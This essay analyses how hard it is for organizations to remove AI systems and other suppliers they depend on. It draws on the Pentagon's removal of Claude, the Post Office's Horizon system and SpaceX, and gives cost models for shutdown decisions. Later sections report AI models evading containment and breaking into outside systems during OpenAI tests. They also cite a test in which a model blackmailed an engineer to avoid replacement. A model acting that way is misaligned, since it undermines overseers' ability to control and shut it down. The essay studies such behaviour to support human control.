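A reasonable objection is that AI versions are replaced too quickly for selection to favor the entrenched ones. GPT-5 spent six months in ChatGPT, which is very little time for an organization to forget how to work without a particular model. Suppose developers in the hypothetical market above withdrew every product after one year and hosts then chose again, with half of the new products entrenched as before. Hosts would always be using 100 products of each kind, so the entrenched share would stay at one half.

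This is a good objection about model versions, but hosts don't start over with each new one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and other models, old conversations and projects continued with newer models, and custom GPTs moved automatically to the closest equivalent. A company that had made 200 custom GPTs for its staff kept them all, but could still use them only in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a temporary option that gives organizations relying on an older model time to adapt to the new one, which also makes it easier for them to remain customers.

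The change is harder for companies that connect their own software to a model. Customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will lose them in January, and Digital Matters reports that OpenAI has no base model left for them to fine-tune. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before it answers, which can slow down older programs or break some of their functions. These customers have to do a good deal of work even if they stay with OpenAI.

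A forced change can therefore be a good moment to leave. Suppose moving to a rival would cost a company $50,000, while staying normally costs nothing. If OpenAI retires the model and adapting to its successor costs $20,000, leaving costs only $30,000 more than staying. The company's collected examples may also be useful for training a rival's model, if the company kept a copy.

Replacing models quickly should weaken a supplier's hold on companies with their own software much more than its hold on people who use ChatGPT directly. Researchers could test this by comparing how many customers of each kind leave in the month when a model retires with how many leave in an ordinary month. If departures rose sharply among companies with their own software but not among ChatGPT's business customers, that would suggest that the product line stays in place because users are moved to the new model automatically.

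Fast replacement could also help a product line stay in use for the wrong reasons. Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated was highest about five years after its creation. They think politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare failures, so it takes years to judge one. An airline that gets a new roster model every year never has five years of experience with any of them. After a serious mistake, the supplier can truthfully reply that the model responsible has already been retired, and the airline will have to decide how much it can infer from that mistake about the next model.

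## Whether organizations can remove what they depend on

Three recent cases are better evidence than the routine retirement of model versions for judging whether a host could give up a supplier altogether. In 2026, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude out of its systems. Britain's Post Office has spent years trying to replace Horizon, the branch accounting system that the Japanese company Fujitsu runs for it. In 2025, the US government looked for SpaceX contracts it could cancel after President Trump quarrelled with the company's founder, Elon Musk. Only Claude is an AI system of the kind discussed so far, but the other two cases show what happens when a host has fewer alternatives.

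### What the Pentagon used Claude for

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop that it was the first leading AI model to run on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

The US military was using Claude in the war with Iran in March 2026. According to a source in the CBS News article *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns faster than human analysts could. At that time, no other AI company had models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

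Claude therefore met the conditions that Hickson's team thought gave a department power. It helped commanders cope with uncertainty, other work depended on its results, and nothing else could immediately take its place. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he had many other vendors to choose from. Other companies did sell comparable models, but the Pentagon still had to approve, install and connect them. An administration official had already told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

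### Why the Pentagon wanted Claude out

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

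Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

The Pentagon's official explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile during the negotiations. Anthropic replied that after it hands over a finished model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the military asks it.

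Two courts reached different conclusions. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account of the technology and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*.

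The evidence about the technology partly addresses the majority's concern. Anthropic couldn't switch off a model on a military network, so the Pentagon didn't need the company's goodwill to keep its existing copy running. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. This had happened on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version with fewer restrictions. Testing before deployment should find many such refusals, but it can't cover every situation that comes up in a war.

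### Some agencies stopped within days

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, announced that it had already blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3.

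The supplier and the order were the same, yet these agencies needed days while the Pentagon needed months. They may have relied on Claude less, or they may have been more willing to let work go undone. The record in the California district court shows when they cut access but not what happened to the work. After the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, it was still finding out what it relied on, and on March 2 it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

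Some military users also found the change easy. A Marine Corps officer told Janes on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investor were already replacing Claude in their defense work in early March.

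### Seven months at the Pentagon

Removing Claude from the rest of the military took much longer, and the deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces most of the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the designation and a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
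| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation, which Anthropic receives the next day | |
| March 6 | A memo gives commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | September 2 |
| April 2 | A nearly identical memo starts the 180 days again | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | September 1 for those contractors |
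| September 10 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved | End of September for the rest |

The California district court dates the first memo to March 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced that day that the designation had taken effect immediately. The legal label did apply immediately, but the models stayed in use.

The April memo no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk, possibly because the California court had temporarily blocked the designation and the February orders a week earlier. The court had expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. Even Anthropic's victory in August did not entitle it to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. The litigation was therefore much more about the penalties than about the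 Pentagon's right to stop using Claude.

Paperwork accounts for some of the delay. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue an order less than a page long. The laboratory's letter reached contractors 132 days after Hegseth's announcement and gave them 54 days to finish, although some contractors had heard earlier. Seven months is therefore a poor measure of how long the technical work took.

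Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a firm might unknowingly use a program that sends requests to Claude. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a full list of these uses by August 1. A host that keeps such a list before it needs one can save weeks.

### Who resisted

Most of the resistance came from people who used Claude or had installed it. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a story in Air Force Times. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

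These employees had some of the control over timing that Crozier's maintenance workers had, because commanders relied on them to do the technical work. But they had less protection, and one official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Others delayed because they expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors discussed whether to switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Such caution was sensible for each of them, since replacing a system twice costs more than waiting, but it means that a host will find removal harder if its staff doubt that the decision is final.

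In the March memo, senior officials also allowed exemptions for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", as Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The uses of Claude that were hardest to replace could therefore last longest, even if they were also the uses in which a fault would do the most damage.

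*Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview despite the designation. Mythos Preview was newer and was then Anthropic's most powerful model. The agency found it too useful to refuse, even as the government was removing Anthropic's products from some other offices.

### Were the early estimates right?

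In March, people close to the work expected a slow transition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to replace the model in Maven and rebuild parts of its software, because many of Maven's prompts and workflows were made with Anthropic's coding tool.

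Scientific American gave similar reasons for expecting delay. Technicians have to disconnect each use of a model separately, and the replacement model has to pass security reviews before anyone can use it on a classified system. Users also have to learn how the new model tends to fail, because different models make different kinds of mistakes.

The Pentagon seems to have moved faster than Saunders expected. On September 10, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Perhaps Saunders had more extensive replacements in mind, since Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon may also have sped up its reviews because the order came from the president.

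Michael had good reason to call the transition a success, and contractors who liked Claude had reason to call it a waste. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, because the rival models changed in those six months. An independent comparison of the analysts' speed and accuracy before and after the switch would be much better evidence than either opinion.

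Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of the merits of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the military would have been stuck with it. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which should make it easier to remove any one of them.

### What the removal cost

Removing Claude meant that engineers had to rebuild software, systems needed security reviews, and work slowed in the meantime. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, including searches through large datasets, by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. This was inefficient, but it shows that some staff still knew how to do the work without Claude. The military had been using Claude for less than two years, and fewer staff might have been able to do this after ten.

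Another official said in September that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about how much losing Claude matters, because the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those limits would have slowed Claude too.

Anthropic stood to lose much more than its contract. It told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. A typical host could not threaten a developer with losses this large. The Pentagon could also count on rival developers wanting its business, so a small company or a city council might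 not be able to replace a supplier in the same way.

### Horizon and the Post Office

The Post Office's experience with Horizon, which it began installing in its branches in 1999, was much worse. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used Horizon to record sales and account for cash. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often held them responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

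The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. Its more than 11,000 branches needed a system to take payments, handle bank deposits and keep accounts, and no other was ready. The Post Office had planned to build its own replacement by 2025, but the press reported in 2024 that the replacement would be up to five years late and that its estimated cost had risen from about £180 million to £1.1 billion.

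Horizon lasted even though many of the subpostmasters who used it had good reason to hate it, and even though Fujitsu promised in January 2024 not to bid for new government work while a public inquiry continued. The Post Office had defended the system for years, which delayed any serious attempt to replace it. After the judgment, it accepted that it needed a new system, but by then thousands of branches had organized their work around the old one.

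The High Court found that the version of Horizon in use in 2019 was much more reliable than earlier ones, so keeping it was easier to justify than keeping the version that had produced many of the false shortfalls. Still, the Post Office had very strong reasons to end its relationship with Fujitsu, and it couldn't do so quickly without closing its counters.

### SpaceX and the US government

The US government had even fewer substitutes for some of SpaceX's services. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested saving money by ending Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

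NASA had paid Boeing to develop a second spacecraft, Starliner, to avoid relying on one company. But Starliner had problems on its first crewed flight in 2024 and came back empty, and its two astronauts eventually returned on a SpaceX Dragon. The government had more choice for launching satellites, because United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin also had contracts for national security missions, but those companies could not immediately take over all of SpaceX's launches.

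The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not cancel most of them because they were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. The review therefore ended before anyone tried to remove the company, so nobody had to delay an order or challenge it in court.

SpaceX also depended on the government, since it would have lost billions of dollars in contracts. Each side threatened the other and then backed down. This fits the research on mutual dependence between firms, but one dispute between two unusual men is weak evidence.

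### Why the results differed

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Horizon | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at stake | Intelligence analysis, planning and coding | Branch payments and accounts | Crew flights and satellite launches |
| Substitutes | Several rival models, not yet approved for classified use | None ready | None ready for crew flights, some for satellites |
| Who or what stood in the way | Users, IT staff and approval rules | Branches' need for a working system, and the Post Office's earlier denials | Agencies that needed the services |
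| Time | About 90% moved in 195 days | Still in use more than five years after the judgment | No general removal attempted |
| Known or estimated cost | Rebuilding, new reviews and slower work | Estimates of up to £1.1 billion | Possible loss of missions |

The availability of substitutes explains these differences better than how much people wanted to keep each system. Claude had the most enthusiastic users, yet the Pentagon replaced most of it in about six months, while Horizon lasted for years with few admirers. This supports the view that competition between developers helps hosts stay in control, at least when several developers sell models that can do the job.

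Other differences may matter too. The Pentagon had used Claude for less than two years, while the Post Office had used Horizon for twenty by the time of the judgment. Engineers could often replace Claude without replacing the program that used it, such as Maven, whereas Horizon was the whole program. The Pentagon also has an enormous budget, and the president had publicly ordered the change. Three cases are too few to separate these causes.

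The cases also make removal look harder than it usually is, because journalists write about a ministry that can't leave its supplier but rarely about an office that cancels a subscription and uses something else the next day. The ten start-ups and the civilian agencies appear in the record only because of the larger dispute. Most organizations that stopped using an AI product in 2026 probably attracted no attention.

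None of these accounts describes a system acting to protect itself. Horizon is ordinary accounting software, SpaceX is a company, and the Pentagon's employees delayed the removal of Claude. The cases are evidence about dependence on software and suppliers, but they don't show how much harder removal would be if a capable AI system also tried to prevent it.

### Would a delay of months matter in an emergency?

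An organization can stop using a system long before it has a replacement. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Pentagon could presumably also have cut off its users within days, but doing so during a war would have meant losing the work they did with Claude. It gave itself six months to replace Claude without a serious interruption.

Suppose a host discovers a fault that costs it $2 million a day while the system runs. Stopping the system would cost $3 million a day in lost work until a replacement is ready.

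| | Keep running until replaced | Stop immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement takes 200 days | $400 million | $600 million |
| Replacement takes 100 days | $200 million | $300 million |
| Replacement takes 200 days, but staff can do much of the work by hand | $400 million | $200 million |

Halving the replacement time halves the loss, but the host would still keep the faulty system running. In the last row, the staff's work reduces the cost of stopping to $1 million a day, and the host does better by stopping at once. Switching suppliers faster therefore helps, but to be willing to stop in an emergency, a host also needs some way to do the work in the meantime. In practice, the daily costs won't be this steady. An office may manage without a system for a weekend and be in serious trouble after a month.

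Delay matters more if the danger is a rare disaster. If a faulty system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster on any given day, the chance is about 0.7% over a week and about 18% over 200 days (1 − 0.999^200). A host that waits for an orderly replacement accepts the larger risk, perhaps without deciding that it is acceptable.

The Pentagon's decision doesn't clearly show how a host would behave in such an emergency. Officials called Claude an unacceptable risk but kept using it during a war, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the officials believed what they wrote, they judged that losing Claude immediately would be even more dangerous, which would show strong dependence on it. If they were mainly punishing Anthropic, as the California court found, they faced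 no safety emergency and could take their time removing Claude.

A developer's emergency halt might not help on a classified network either, because Anthropic couldn't reach its models there. The host would have to stop them. If ChatGPT and Grok had the same fault as Anthropic's models, the Pentagon would have to rely on the people who still knew how to do the work in Excel.

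## What would keep shutdown possible

A host that suspects its AI system of a serious fault has to weigh the expected harm against the work it would lose by stopping before a replacement is ready. It should stop when

p × H > v × (1 − f) × T

where p is the probability that the fault causes harm, H is the cost of that harm, v is the value of the system's work per day, f is the share of that work the organization can do without the system, and T is the number of days until a replacement is running. Dividing the right-hand side by H gives the lowest probability at which stopping is worthwhile.

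Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve payments, and the work is worth €4 million a day. The bank's security team suspects that someone has tampered with the system. If the team is right, criminals will steal €500 million within a week.

| | Work staff can do | Days to replace | Cost of stopping | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 10 | €4 million | 0.8% |
| Year 3 | 50% | 40 | €80 million | 16% |
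| Year 6 | 10% | 100 | €360 million | 72% |
| Year 8 | 10% | 150 | €540 million | Over 100% |

In the first year, the bank should shut the system down even if it only faintly suspects a theft. By the eighth, it would lose more from a shutdown than from the theft, even if the theft were certain. The bank needs to be more certain before a shutdown is worthwhile if other people bear part of the harm. If customers would bear three quarters of the loss and the bank counts only its own share, it needs to be 64% sure in the third year instead of 16%.

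The bank can also halt the system for a day to investigate. In the sixth year, that costs €3.6 million if the suspicion is wrong and €360 million if it is right, because the system then has to stay off. If a day is enough to find out, halting is worthwhile when

p × 500 > p × 360 + (1 − p) × 3.6

which is true for any probability above about 2.5%. The bank should therefore be much readier to order a short halt than a permanent stop. By the eighth year the investigation would be pointless, since the bank would keep the system running whatever it found.

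### What the bank can do beforehand

A host that has become the weaker party can reduce what it needs from the system or find other sources, two of the four changes Emerson listed. The bank could pay €3 million a year to keep enough payment analysts to do half the work. In the sixth year, this would cut the cost of stopping to €200 million and the probability needed to 40%. The analysts would have to handle real payments regularly, because an annual exercise may not be enough if skills fade as quickly as the Polish colonoscopy results suggest they might. They would be slower than the system and may make more mistakes.

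For another €2 million a year, the bank could keep a second supplier connected and test it regularly, so that switching takes 10 days. With the analysts as well, stopping would cost €20 million, and the bank should stop if it is more than 4% sure. Together, the two measures cost €5 million a year and save €340 million each time the bank has to stop, so they pay for themselves if that happens more than once in 68 years. That may not persuade a manager who has to cut this year's budget.

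If the system is equally likely to cause the harm on any day, the comparison doesn't depend on T, just as it didn't for the host whose fault cost $2 million a day. In the sixth year, the bank should then stop the system if the daily risk is above 0.72%, and only the analysts would lower that figure.

The bank could also limit what the system may do, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment above €100,000. Customers would wait longer for large payments, but a tampered system could steal far less. If the possible theft fell to €50 million, the bank would have less reason to stop the system, because leaving it on would be less risky.

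Finally, the bank can agree in advance who may order a halt. Frimpong distinguishes formal governance, such as ethics committees and reporting procedures, from actual control over a system, and warns that an advisory committee without a veto adds only formal governance. The bank would do better to name one officer on each shift who has the means to stop the system. If the officer halts the system whenever the probability reaches 2.5%, 39 of every 40 halts at that level will be unnecessary. An officer whom colleagues blamed for the first three may be afraid to order a fourth, so the bank also has to agree in advance not to punish reasonable mistakes.

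### When the backup fails too

A second supplier helps only if it still works when the first one doesn't. If two suppliers are each unavailable 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.04% of the time. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud company they share, that figure rises to about 1%, which is 25 times as high. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, although competing developers run them.

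Similar models can also make the same mistakes even when they run on separate computers. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared models and infrastructure can turn isolated failures into correlated ones across groups of institutions.

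The bank should therefore ask which cloud each supplier uses, and test the second model on cases that the first got wrong. It could also keep an older rule-based program as a further fallback. That program would block more honest customers but would be unlikely to share a language model's faults.

### Exit plans in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Such services would normally include an AI system that approves a bank's payments.

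Under DORA, the firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It has to document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. Before signing, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on that supplier or closely connected ones. DORA allows the firm to use several suppliers but does not require it to.

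The transition period is useful if a supplier raises its prices or goes out of business. It is much less useful if the system itself is dangerous, because the bank would be paying to keep using it. In that case, DORA's separate rules on business continuity are more relevant. They require firms to plan for disruptions and test those plans at least once a year.

DORA is too new for anyone to know whether exit plans work, but an earlier case suggests they can fail despite long preparation. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers off the computer systems of Lloyds, its former owner. The data moved successfully, but the new platform failed, and up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. Reading through an exit plan at a yearly meeting would not have prevented this kind of failure.

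### Plans for failing banks

Since the financial crisis of 2008, large banks have also had to plan for their own failure. The US Dodd-Frank Act requires them to explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way, and regulators can restrict a bank whose plan isn't credible. In April 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. They later rejected Wells Fargo's revised plan too, and stopped the bank from buying non-bank businesses until it produced a better one. EU authorities write the plans themselves and can order a bank to remove obstacles to carrying them out.

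These plans have a mixed record in bank failures. When Spain's Banco Popular ran out of cash in June 2017, European authorities sold it to Santander overnight for €1, and its branches opened as usual the next morning. The authorities had planned to keep the bank going by making its investors absorb the losses, but that would not have supplied the cash it needed. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse but arranged a sale to UBS with government support instead, partly because they feared that carrying out the plan would spread the crisis. In both cases, the authorities' task was much easier because a buyer was willing to take over the business.

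An AI developer could protect its customers from its own bankruptcy by depositing its model's weights with a trusted organization, which would let another company run the model if the developer failed. However, the deposit would give thieves another copy to steal, and changing operators would not help if the model itself were at fault.

### OpenAI stops its own research

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended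 to release.

Stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to the same document. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model uses. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A month later, another escape showed how such a rule can fail. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

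OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers against the same kind of escape, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one.

OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, makes it easier to carry out a decision to shut down a model. A model working on a long task sends many separate requests for computing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks whether each job still has permission to continue, and refuses the next request if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software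 refuses every request from the jobs it covers, so that models stop instead of continuing to run. A technical fault in Control Room could therefore interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop a job. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff then use the full 30 minutes to check it, the halt would account for only about 1% of the total time. OpenAI could save much more time by helping staff decide faster than by shortening the halt.

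### Why customers make a difference

OpenAI's customer services run on separate infrastructure, outside Control Room, and have their own procedures for withdrawing a model. Research and customer use also carry different risks because models in development may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

When OpenAI pauses a research run, it bears most of the loss itself, in delayed work and idle chips. It can decide alone and resume when it is ready. When it withdraws a model that customers rely on, every customer has its own v, f and T. One may lose an afternoon, while another can't process payments for three months. OpenAI can't easily tell them apart, and some customers may cause harm if they suddenly stop working.

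Stopping a model is therefore easiest before customers depend on it. During the September pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). No customer had to replace anything. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had paused access to an internal model after it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Only a limited group had access, and the company was monitoring them. Releasing a model gradually gives a developer time to find faults while stopping it would still cause little disruption.

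OpenAI's staff are like customers in that they use its models in their work. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed internal use of its most advanced systems along with training, so the staff had evidently managed without those systems for a while. They presumably still had older models, so this is weak evidence that they could give up AI altogether.

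Competition can also discourage research pauses, because a developer that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, and a longer pause would put it further behind. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

One remedy is to require a justification for continuing to use a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A host could likewise renew a contract only after someone has shown how the work would continue without the system. Most hosts would find this tedious, and some would probably complete the paperwork without testing whether the work could continue.

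### Does preserving a model make it easier to retire?

Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models. It also interviews a model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them. Caswell describes such interviews as part of how some models are now retired.

One of Anthropic's reasons for preserving retired models is safety, since some models resisted being replaced in its tests. A model may have less reason to resist if retirement doesn't destroy it and it has an acceptable way to object. The company also mentions users who value a particular model, researchers who want to study old ones, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally.

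This reasoning is plausible for a model that wants to exist, or to run again one day. If it values future operation at 10 points and thinks it has a 20% chance of running again if it accepts retirement, preservation is worth 2 points, which it might lose by resisting and getting caught. But a model that wants punctual flights, or influence over the world, gains almost nothing from preservation, because its stored weights can't act on those goals while a successor with different goals does its job.

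Test results support this doubt to some extent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement was described as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when the replacement did not share them. The model's response therefore depended partly on whether its replacement would share its values, which preserving the old model's weights doesn't determine.

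A promise to preserve a model works only if the model believes it, and a developer that goes bankrupt may be unable to keep it. Training a model on such promises could also teach it to treat its own continuation as important when it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers could check the effect of these promises by running the same test, in which the model faces replacement, with a credible promise of preservation, with a promise that the successor will share the model's goals, with both, and with neither.

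Preserving a retired model's weights benefits people because the developer can bring the model back. This makes retiring a model by mistake much less serious, so the developer can act on weaker evidence. The weights have to stay secure, because a thief could run a dangerous retired model without any of the developer's controls.

### Who gets to stop what

Some people will object that making AI systems easy to stop gives more power to whoever can order the stop. A government could threaten a developer that criticizes it, or an owner could cut off a service that political opponents use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this objection some support, because the more easily a military can replace a supplier, the harder it is for that supplier to hold to its restrictions, such as a refusal to support mass surveillance.

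But that supplier could also hold out for other things, including higher prices and weaker safety rules, and its customers would have to hope that its values stayed good. The objection is much stronger against a central switch than against exit plans. If each hospital can stop using a system and carry on working, no single person gains control over all the hospitals, and each can better resist a supplier or official who threatens to cut it off. A central switch that lets one office stop a system everywhere could be valuable in an emergency, but whoever controls that office could abuse it.

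Lawmakers could limit such a switch by making emergency orders expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renews them, and by requiring the government to publish its reasons. They could also require two officials to agree. Suppose each official is reachable within an hour 90% of the time. If both must approve, the government can act within the hour at most 81% of the time. If either can act alone, that rises to 99%, but one official could then misuse the power. Letting either official act seems reasonable for a halt of a few hours, because a mistaken order does limited damage and is easy to reverse. Requiring both seems better for a shutdown of months, because a mistake would do far more damage and there is usually time to reach the second official.
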